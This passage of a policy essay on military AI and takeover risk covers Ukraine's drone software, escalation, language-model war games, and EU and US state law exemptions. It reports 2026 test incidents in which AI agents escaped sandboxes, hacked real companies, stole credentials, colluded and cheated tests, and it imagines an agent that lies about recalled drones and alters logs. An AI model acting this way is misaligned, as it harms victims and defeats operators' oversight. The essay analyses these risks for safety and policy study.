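Ukraine's Delta software gives its forces a shared picture of the battlefield, but people still make the plans. CSIS expects such software to take over decisions eventually, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon, and Delta already holds much of the information an agent would need. But after more than four years of full-scale war, Russia and Ukraine have mainly produced better narrow systems and better ways to connect them. Cheap drones have little room for large computers, and a unit that needs to beat a new jammer by next week will do that sooner with a small fix than with a general agent.

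This evidence covers drones much better than office work or hacking, because CSIS set out to explain drone warfare and Russian or Ukrainian intelligence services would not disclose an agent inside an enemy's network. It still counts against the idea that a desperate war quickly leads militaries to put general agents into weapons.

### Three ways a smaller war could matter

The war in Ukraine is also what Kempkey and colleagues call a non-great-power conflict, a term that includes wars between a great power and a smaller state. They propose three ways such wars could lead to loss of control.

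War pressures governments to deploy AI early. Delay means losing territory and lives, so a government may connect a model to its command or supply networks before anyone has tested it properly. A misaligned model that peacetime testers would have held back could then go into service.

The second pathway is that governments give agents broad permissions, and it is strongest in fragile states where a long war has left ministries short of staff. A government that has lost half its treasury officials might let an agent pay soldiers and suppliers. The agent would then have access to sensitive information and could move money without approval. If it also paid for computing time abroad, the few remaining officials might not know the accounts well enough to notice. An agent could just as well improve such a government by keeping better records and reducing corruption, as long as it helped officials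 supervise instead of replacing them.

In the third pathway, war makes a failure harder to detect and stop. Leaders who believe that AI will decide the war may build it into systems that are hard to remove later. Different armies' agents may also interact in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one alone. Outsiders may not see what is happening in a war zone, or may be unable to tell a rogue agent from an enemy attack. Even if they identify the agent, they may have no safe way to reach its servers, for example in a city held by a militia. Satellite images and open-source investigators would help outsiders see what is happening, but would help much less with reaching the servers.

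The argument holds only if safety reduces something that a government at war cares about, such as speed, capability or autonomy, a condition that Kempkey and colleagues state openly. If an aligned model works just as well as a less aligned one, the pressure of war gives a government no reason to choose the less aligned one. Governments at war may even become more careful, because an unreliable system can lose a battle.

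The condition is more likely to hold for some safety measures than for others. Developers train a model to behave well before an army gets it, so this requires nothing from the army. EdgeRunner found that removing refusals can make a model worse at military tasks. Supervision and testing take time, however, and a drone that needs a link to its operator is useless once jamming cuts that link. War therefore seems more likely to make armies loosen permissions and shorten tests than seek out badly aligned models, which makes the second pathway more convincing than the first.

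Kempkey and colleagues rate how likely smaller wars are to increase the risks of terrorism and of war between great powers, on a British intelligence scale that assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely". They don't rate the effect on loss of control this way, because they consider the links so speculative that numbers would give "false precision". They are also unsure whether these wars would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI already creates. Their caution seems right. Ukraine is the best available test, but it mainly tests the first pathway, because its ministries have kept working.

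All three pathways also require the warring parties to have access to highly capable models. Open weights make this easier. The House Homeland Security Committee lists near-frontier performance among the reasons Chinese open models have spread. A government in a civil war could download the same models as an American start-up.

### What rivalry adds

An army that prefers predictable systems may give them up if it thinks its enemy has done so. Suppose a general staff puts the harm from fighting without AI agents against an enemy made faster by them at 100, and the expected harm from using its own poorly tested agents at 10. It should switch once it thinks the chance that the enemy has such agents is above 10 percent, and secrecy makes a 10 percent chance hard to rule out. Once it switches, the enemy has more reason to do the same.

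The calculation changes if the staff takes takeover risk seriously. Even a 1 percent chance of a disaster a hundred times worse than facing the faster enemy would add as much expected harm to using the agents as certainly facing that enemy. The staff should then keep the agents out, however sure it was that it would face a faster enemy. The effect of rivalry therefore depends partly on whether military planners count this risk. The RAND review found little sign in Chinese journals that they do, and Hegseth's January memo ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment".

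Analysts on both sides already cite the other's military AI. CSIS uses Russia's progress with autonomous drones to argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Probasco and colleagues conclude from the PLA's quick prototyping that American leaders should reform procurement and experiment faster. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted that PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI increased in the spring, during the war with Iran.

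Scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology have warned that autonomous weapons in the hands of a "hegemonic country" would make military intervention easier and could start an arms race. The same university is testing the 200-drone swarms. A PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box" after Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons. These warnings are probably sincere, but fear of American weapons also gives China a reason to build its own.

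Rival governments can sometimes agree to limit military AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already wanted that, and neither expected to gain from doing otherwise. Limits on command and cyber agents are harder to agree on, because these agents could give an advantage in every week of a war. Probasco and colleagues doubt that Washington and Beijing will make binding commitments on decision-support systems, but think that talks could produce minimum technical standards. Either government would struggle to check whether the other was following those standards, since outsiders can't see what an agent on a classified network is permitted to do.

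## Accidents, escalation and loss of control compared

If an army rushes to adopt AI agents because it fears its rival's agents, a system may make a disastrous mistake, two systems may provoke each other into a fight, or a system may work against the people who are supposed to control it. All three can look like loss of control, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing to prevent another.

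### One strait, three failures

Suppose a navy patrols a strait with armed drones, and a rival navy on the other shore does the same.

In an accident, a system makes an error while doing the task it was given. The drones' classifier learned to recognise attack boats from photographs taken in summer. In winter a fishing crew stretches a grey cover over its deck, and the classifier labels the boat as hostile. The officer on duty has seen it classify hundreds of boats correctly and approves the shot. Engineers can then find the images that caused the error, add similar ones to the training data and retrain the classifier, which will not resist. The navy would probably restrict the drones and keep using them, as the US Army did after the Patriot shootings.

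Accidents can still kill many people. The strike on the Iranian girls' school killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven was used in that campaign, but this does not show that it selected the school as a target.

Unintended escalation can happen when every system works as designed. Two navies might each program their drones to answer the other side's actions with 10 percent more force, by sending more drones and flying closer. Either could defend the rule as moderate, since a slightly stronger reply should discourage the other side. If each reply takes five seconds, the fleets exchange 24 replies in two minutes, and the force used grows almost tenfold (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8). An encounter that began with four drones now involves about forty, and the duty officer may still be trying to reach a superior by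 telephone. If both sides had answered with 10 percent less force, the encounter would have shrunk to 8 percent of its original size.

Stock markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push American share prices about 9 percent below their opening level, mostly within minutes. The Chicago exchange's software helped to stop the fall by automatically pausing trading in one important contract for five seconds. No one has the power to pause two rival navies the way an exchange can pause all its traders.

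Loss of control requires a system that pursues aims its operators did not intend and resists correction. Suppose the navy puts an agent built on a general model in charge of the patrol schedule, after training it in a simulator that rewarded hours of coverage. The agent learns to pursue coverage for its own sake. When a commander orders half the drones home to calm the rival, the agent falsely reports that it has lost contact with them. When a technician goes to check the radio logs, the agent alters them, because it treats any attempt at correction as an obstacle to coverage.

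| Failure | Warning signs | What limits the harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Errors in trials, near misses, complaints from crews | The system's range, weapons and numbers | Repair the fault or confine the system to conditions where it works |
| Unintended escalation | Closer and more frequent encounters, with each side blaming the other | Fuel, ammunition and leaders who can call their forces back, unless the conflict turns nuclear | Slower or weaker automatic replies on both sides, and a direct line between commanders |
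| Loss of control | Rule-breaking to finish a task, missing records, attempts to gain unneeded access | The agent's abilities and permissions | Cut off access early, stop every copy and find out where the aim came from |

A navy can usually learn from an accident. Nobody would be able to apply the lessons of a successful AI takeover, so people would have to act on warning signs before it happened. That is harder to justify to a commander, because the agent may have done nothing worse than bend a rule while getting good results.

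### War games with language models

No war is known to have begun because two AI systems provoked each other, so researchers study escalation with war games. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the scenario was worded.

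Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adds that such studies typically asked for a single decision or used very simple payoffs, so players had no chance to build a reputation or learn from each other. Payne had three newer models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

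| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, through simulated accidents |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. When a model took a nuclear step, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. The models' options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, but no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions.

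GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between conditions. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every game against another model, so testing only that condition would have made it look like the safe choice. When the scenario set a date after which defeat would be final, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time.

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a side chose a nuclear-level move, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would carry out a move one to three steps more severe, and only that side would know this was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way. It had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

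The game's rules reward escalation. Territory goes to whichever side escalates more, in proportion to the difference, and enough territory wins the game. Refusing to concede was therefore partly good play, since a player that conceded would usually lose ground. But the rules don't explain the differences between models. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini had escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes by the time their game ended on turn 16.

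The study has other weaknesses. Payne grants that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so they may not fully explain the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. No people played the game for comparison. The experiment also tested the models' judgment but not whether machines would act too fast for people to supervise, because each turn ended only when both models had finished choosing.

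As Payne says, nobody proposes letting a language model launch nuclear weapons. The results matter more for a planning agent that drafts options for a headquarters. If the model almost never includes concessions among its options, an officer with little time may not notice that they are missing.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

The best evidence on loss of control now comes from an incident on real computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had cut the agents off from the internet and, in most of the tests, from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents still left one another messages on an internal system, divided up work, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test.

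The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some copied private test data into a public collection. Others gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

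The first message between agents dates from 12 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know what it meant. Their repairs incidentally wiped the message board, and agents had set up another by 8 July. On 20 July, more than two months after the first message, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

The agents simply wanted to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would also check their method. OpenAI thinks earlier training had rewarded similar cheating.

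OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The outside check on its account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was done by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test machines online, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

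Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the company was real, and it continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped once it worked out that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

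Other testers found similar problems. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the British government's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American reports that a testing error at Meta gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then broke into another company.

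### Accident or loss of control?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained to Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. The Anthropic cases look more like accidents, because someone left a connection open, someone else gave false instructions, and the models did roughly what they were told. Anthropic judges them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

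The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* disagrees in part. It argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases show the same pattern, in which a model kept going after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Opus 4.7's behavior supports this reading, because the model continued after a simulation had become a less plausible explanation. Another model stopped, which supports Anthropic's hope that newer models do better, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

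OpenAI's incident comes closer to loss of control. Its agents defeated a barrier that people had deliberately put in place, and restored their message board after a repair removed it. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

The October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues sets a stricter standard. It grades studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and none of the 19 studies did well on external validity, how far a result from an artificial experiment would hold in ordinary use. The incidents fill part of this gap, since nobody staged the break-ins and the victims were real. But they still weren't ordinary use, because the companies had asked the models to hack and had switched off safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked its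 models' behaviour in a released product.

The incidents offer much less support for the other properties. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence that models can copy themselves and survive independently as "speculative", the weakest grade, because the only two studies had conflicting results. Anthropic found no case in which Claude tried to copy itself out of its test. OpenAI's agents were trying to get answers to a test, and there is no sign that they had a goal that would continue after it.

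Uuk and colleagues also judged it weakly implausible that models have situational awareness, meaning an accurate understanding of what they are and where they are operating. Mythos 5's behaviour fits that judgment. It wrote early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Poor situational awareness makes a planned takeover harder but an accident more likely. Armed forces rehearse constantly, and an agent that mistook a real war for an exercise might do things it would otherwise refuse to do.

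These tests resemble military hacking more than office chatbot use. A cyber unit would also want a model that attacks without refusing, works for days and keeps looking for a way in when the first attempt fails. Just Security describes the 2026 incidents as warning shots that did little damage, and predicts that the stakes would be much higher if a government lost control of agents it had sent against real targets.

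### Three views of the main danger

People who write about military AI disagree about which of these failures deserves the most attention, partly because they are afraid of different outcomes.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry most about wars that governments start on purpose. When weapons replace soldiers, fewer of a country's own troops die, so its leaders face less opposition when they attack a weaker country. Between equal powers, low-casualty clashes become more common, and any of them could escalate. This risk doesn't require superhuman AI or a malfunction, and it grows as the weapons improve, so better engineering won't remove it. They want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield and to disclose what their weapons can do.

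This is a good argument about incentives, but it is hard to test. Aircraft and missiles have long let strong countries attack weak ones with few losses, and autonomous weapons may simply continue that trend.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, asked which military uses of AI could kill at least a million people across several world regions, over a period of minutes to several years. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to do so soon, because of limits on production and cost. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, and outlined six scenarios in which AI makes nuclear escalation more likely.

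The point about cost may not hold for long. If it took ten drones to kill one person, killing a million people would take ten million drones, far more than the number of nuclear weapons needed. At $5,000 each, the drones would cost $50 billion, slightly less than the Pentagon requested for its drone warfare group for a single year. Launching them in several regions against armed opponents would be much harder than buying them, so the conclusion still seems right for now.

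Maas and colleagues put future general AI outside their main subject, though they warned that it could be especially dangerous in military hands. By 2026 other writers had made it a main subject. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Paul Scharre of CNAS argues that the dangers go well beyond autonomous weapons. He expects militaries to adopt agents over the next few years for tasks ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations. The general models behind these agents fail in unfamiliar ways, are open to manipulation, and have lied to and schemed against their users in demonstrations.

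A related report from CNAS (2026) calls scheming by AI a new kind of insider threat. Armies already guard against disloyal insiders by vetting people, limiting what each can see and requiring two people for the most dangerous actions. Limits on access should work on agents too. The two-person rule is less promising, because two copies of one model might share a secret aim, which two officers seldom do. In the OpenAI incident, one agent paused over whether an attack was authorised, and another told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

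Only the last of these three views is directly about takeover. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could be right about future drone wars, but those wars would make takeover more likely only if they also changed what governments allow general agents to do.

### How one failure leads to another

War could do that. If the two navies survive their two-minute clash in the strait, the side that lost more drones will probably conclude that its officers were too slow, and let its software fire without approval next time. The other side will hear about it and do the same. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* already makes a similar case for headquarters. It argues that the traditional military staff is too slow for a war in which agents work in milliseconds, and proposes smaller staffs that rely on AI.

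That proposal is reasonable if the agents are reliable, and it does not require removing people from the decision to fire. But each staff cut leaves fewer people who could take the work back. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a spectrum of increasing autonomy in American military AI and argues that it directly shapes how people take part in decisions. In a crisis, an army could move toward more autonomy in a week by granting emergency permissions, then forget to cancel them.

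Access to weapons makes a misaligned agent more dangerous even if its aim is no worse. If the agent pursuing more hours of coverage controls only a schedule, the most it can do is falsify reports. If it also controls the drones' weapons, it could use them to keep away the ship that comes to collect the drones, or it could treat the recall as an enemy trick. People would then have to fight it to take away its access.

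An accident can also start an escalation, as it did in Payne's games, because the other side sees the act but not the mistake behind it. A loss of control can do the same. For five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, the public knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry and the agent had belonged to the American military, Beijing would have had to decide during those days whether it was under attack. An American statement that the agent had acted on its own would have been hard to believe, even if it was true.

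Kempkey and colleagues argue that proxy wars never brought the superpowers into direct war during the Cold War because leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide, kept some distance from their allies' actions and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Faster systems threaten that decision time in particular. There are also many conflicts in which a mistake could happen. In 2024, 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since records began in 1946.

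### Obedient machines in the hands of a few

In all three failures, the people in command would prefer to avoid the result. A fourth danger is a military AI that works perfectly and obeys a small group that wants to seize power. People would still be in charge, so this would not be AI takeover, but it could be just as hard to reverse.

Soldiers have often stopped coups by refusing to take part, but a machine that carries out every authenticated order would not refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. The special forces they were counting on did not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

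A smaller group is also much easier to keep loyal and quiet. Suppose a plot needs a thousand participants, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of refusing publicly or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does either is 0.995^1000, or less than 1 percent. If agents and drones do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true figures would differ. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell of about 20 people shows how far software can already shrink a staff.

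Little has been published on the military version of this danger compared with accidents or misalignment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues briefly warn that weapons that replace soldiers threaten representative government unless safeguards prevent tyrannical use. The case therefore rests on history and reasoning about incentives rather than experiments. Plotters would still have to deal with courts, police, rival commanders and a public that could strike, and their machines would need fuel and repairs.

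Unlike an AI takeover, a coup does not require strategically aware AI, because the plotters supply the plan. A fleet of ordinary armed drones with reliable target recognition might be enough. The narrow weapons that contribute least to takeover risk could therefore add a great deal to coup risk, as could planning agents that let a few people direct those weapons.

Someone helping to adapt a model for the military could also train it in advance to favour one person's commands in certain circumstances. Experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that ordinary tests might miss this, because a model can behave normally until a particular cue appears.

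Some safeguards would help against both a coup and a takeover. A legislature or court could require officials from separate institutions to approve any use of armed systems at home, and require logs that no single commander can alter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest placing independent watchdogs in the command centres for autonomous weapons. Training a model to refuse plainly unlawful orders would make it more like the Soviet special forces who refused to storm the Russian parliament building in 1991, but it may also refuse when its commander is right.

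Other safeguards can reduce one risk while increasing another. NSPM-11 stops a supplier from switching off a military system without the government's consent. A supplier with that power could extort an army, but removing it also removes one possible check on plotters inside the government. Shutdown codes raise the same difficulty. If only five officers can stop or change an agent, an intruder or a scheming agent has few people to deceive, and a would-be dictator has few to recruit.

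## How much of the takeover risk the military exemption accounts for

Ending a military exemption would lower the risk of AI takeover only if civilian law then required someone to test, limit or stop a system that an armed force would otherwise have left alone. The size of the effect therefore depends on what those laws require, and of whom. Most of the duties apply to companies that develop general models, and an army is usually only a customer of those companies.

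### The European exemptions

The best-known exemption is Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act. According to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the Act "does not apply to AI systems where and in so far they are" sold, supplied or "used with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers contractors as well as armies. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market, if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes.

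*Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, addresses the question of mixed uses raised by the word "exclusively". If a company sells the same planning agent to a haulage firm and an army, the company must comply with the Act because one purpose is civilian, but the army's own use stays outside it. If the army later lends its copy to the police, even temporarily, the police must make sure it meets the Act's requirements. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them.

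The drafters justified the exemption partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states. For defence, they added that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework". Public international law includes the law of war, but it does little to address an army losing control of its own software, so this justification fits weapons better than planning or hacking agents.

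Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", but the Act also puts duties on companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the wording of INNOQ's *Article 2*. On a literal reading, a laboratory that sells a general model to the European public keeps those duties even if armies buy the model too. The duties are relevant to takeover because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, the EU's code of practice for such models lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess.

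A laboratory's private use of a new model may still fall outside the Act. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. The Commission describes the military exemption as applying to systems "exclusively designed for" military purposes, but Article 2(3) also exempts a civilian product that an army uses only for military work.

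Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, expect disputes over the exemption's boundary. Existing EU case law may narrow the exemption, and national security is hard to separate from the public security that police handle. In July 2026, legislators amended other paragraphs of Article 2 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* but left the exemption unchanged.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe (2024) text states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to work "related to the protection of its national security interests", provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions.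 A government could therefore choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence agencies.

The European Commission (2025) traces the treaty's defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding Statute, so the exclusion does not reflect a judgement about how dangerous military AI is. Ending it would also do little to reduce takeover risk, because the treaty commits governments to general principles such as transparency, oversight and accountability, and does not prescribe tests for models.

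### What developers must do in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as the Pentagon's largest suppliers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Any developer the law covers has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat to life.

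All of this still applies when a developer sells the same model to the military, but the sale changes what the developer has to consider. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident can involve a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and an army is a user. But the definition leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess risks from the Pentagon's lawful use of its model. An escaped agent's actions would hardly be lawful activity that the government chose, but a developer could argue that the risk came from a lawful deployment.

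The rules on incidents have similar gaps. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that deceived a general but not the developer would not fit that description. Developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or injury. This part of the definition does not mention catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for federal activity does not seem to affect it. A developer that learned of a fatal loss of control on a military network would apparently have to report it.

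The Pentagon could prevent disclosure under SB 53 by contract, because the law "shall not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A clause forbidding the developer to disclose anything about a classified network would probably be enough.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed an amended version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law and has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and repeat offenders face fines of up to $3 million. New York has no equivalent of California's clause on federal contracts, so a secrecy term in such a contract would not by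 itself excuse a developer from complying, though federal secrecy law would still override the state's rules.

Neither state sets a safety standard that a model has to pass. A developer decides what goes in its own framework, and the authorities can fine it for breaking its promises. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

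### Three ways an army gets its model

How much of this reaches the military depends on who trains the model and who changes it afterwards.

When an army uses an unmodified commercial model, such as the version of ChatGPT on the GenAI.mil portal, civilian law has already had most of the effect it can have. The laboratory has assessed the model and published its summary, and the army's copy includes any improvements that resulted. The law does not cover how the army uses the model, including the permissions it grants.

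The laws are less clear about versions made only for the military, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov models. Under both state laws, supplying the Pentagon counts as deployment because the Pentagon is a third party, so a substantially modified version needs a new report. But the developer decides what counts as substantial, and only has to explain in its framework how it decides. It may remove details to protect national security, but it must describe what it removed as far as security permits and keep the full text for five years.

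If a contractor makes the changes, there may be no report, because both states define a frontier developer by the computing power it has used to train a model. A contractor that buys a finished model and trains it on another million examples would use only a tiny fraction of the threshold. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on just 6,000 examples changed a model's behaviour broadly, so computing power is a poor guide to which changes deserve further review.

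If a government trained its own frontier model, civilian law would hardly apply. New York defines a developer as a person or a nongovernmental body. California has no such definition, but it excludes lawful federal activity, and American states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations. The EU exempts military systems regardless of who builds them.

| Case | What civilian law still requires | What it leaves to the military |
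|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | Risk assessment and a public summary by the laboratory | Permissions, supervision and testing in military settings |
| Military-only version | A new, possibly redacted report if the laboratory changes the model substantially | The same, plus most changes that contractors make |
| State-trained model | Almost nothing | Everything |

No armed force has announced a state-trained frontier model, so for now the exemption matters mainly in the first two cases.

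### A calculation with invented numbers

The first four of the five questions about the military route can be expressed as probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Their product is the chance of a takeover by that route over some period, say ten years. The fifth question, about civilian law, changes one of the four probabilities. All the numbers below are invented to show how the parts fit together and are not estimates.

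| Step | Armed forces | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| They use a highly capable general model | 0.9 | 1 |
| They run it as an agent with wide permissions | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The agent is misaligned badly enough to seek power | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.002 |

The armed forces get a lower figure for permissions because their agents mostly give advice so far, while laboratories let agents write code and run experiments. The armed forces get a higher figure for failing to stop an agent because fewer people who understand the model can watch it. The two routes add up to 0.0029, and military systems account for 31 percent of that.

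The exemption accounts for less than that 31 percent, because most of the military risk would remain if civilian law applied. Suppose civilian rules would cut the military's "not stopped" figure from 0.1 to 0.08. The military product would then fall from 0.0009 to 0.00072, so the exemption would account for the difference of 0.00018, about 6 percent of the total. In general, the exemption's share is the military's share multiplied by the fraction of military failures that civilian rules would prevent, which is a fifth in this example.

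Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change | Military share | Exemption's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 6% |
| Military permissions rise to 0.8 | 64% | 13% |
| Military adaptation doubles misalignment to 0.1 | 47% | 9% |
| Civilian rules would halve "not stopped" to 0.05 | 31% | 16% |
| Other users of AI add 0.002 to the total | 18% | 4% |

People argue most about the misalignment figure, but it cancels out of both shares as long as it is the same in both columns. If misalignment were a hundred times less likely than 0.05, the total would be a hundred times smaller, but the shares would still be 31 and 6 percent. Permissions don't cancel out, so a military that moved from advisory agents to agents with broad powers would double its share.

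### If both sectors run the same model

Armed forces buy their models from the laboratories, so the same hidden flaw could be present in military and laboratory systems alike. Adding the two products leaves out this overlap because it treats them as separate routes to disaster.

In the extreme case, a takeover would start on a military network only in circumstances where the laboratory's own copies would have taken over anyway. The total risk would then be 0.002, and neither removing every military agent nor ending the exemption would reduce it. The 31 percent would still be calculated correctly, but a legislator could not use it to estimate how much risk a new law could prevent.

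Copies of one model could also help each other, as OpenAI's agents did when they left each other messages. Suppose a laboratory's chance of failing to stop its agents doubles to 0.1 whenever the military is running the same model with wide permissions, which happens 18 percent of the time with the numbers above. The laboratory product then rises from 0.002 to 0.00236. If the two routes otherwise stay separate, the military's presence now accounts for 0.00126 of the 0.00326 total, or 39 percent. Classified networks are mostly cut off from the internet, which makes this kind of help harder, so overlap seems more likely at present.

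A shared model also makes rules for developers more useful. If better training cut the misalignment figure from 0.05 to 0.047 in both columns, it would lower the total risk by as much as ending the exemption would.

The military figures are also linked to one another. Kempkey and colleagues suggested that war could loosen permissions and weaken supervision at the same time. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a major war, in which the permissions figure rises to 0.8 and the "not stopped" figure to 0.5. The peacetime figures must then be about 0.13 and 0.06 to keep the averages at 0.2 and 0.1. The military product rises from 0.0009 to 0.0021, and its share becomes 51 percent, although no average has changed. Multiplying averages therefore understates the military share if the worst conditions tend to occur together.

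### The case that the laws already reach the right place

One argument that the exemption matters little is that laboratories run general models as agents before any army can buy them. SB 53 covers that internal use, and the frameworks it requires must address the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a dangerous aim arises in training, the laboratory is the best place to catch it, and correcting it there also protects military users.

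They can also point out that ending the exemption would require little of the military. If California or New York applied its law to the Pentagon tomorrow, the military would have to publish a framework of its own design, with the sensitive parts blacked out, and report incidents to state officials, most of whom have no security clearance. That probably wouldn't lead a commander to revoke an agent's login. The laws would also have no force in China, where a military unit can run DeepSeek on an isolated network regardless of what the EU or California decides.

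The argument is weaker in Europe, where the AI Act doesn't cover research before release. It also assumes that the army runs a model close to the one the developer tested. But contractors may have retrained the model, and its behaviour may depend on tools and data the developer never saw.

### The case that the laws miss the most dangerous place

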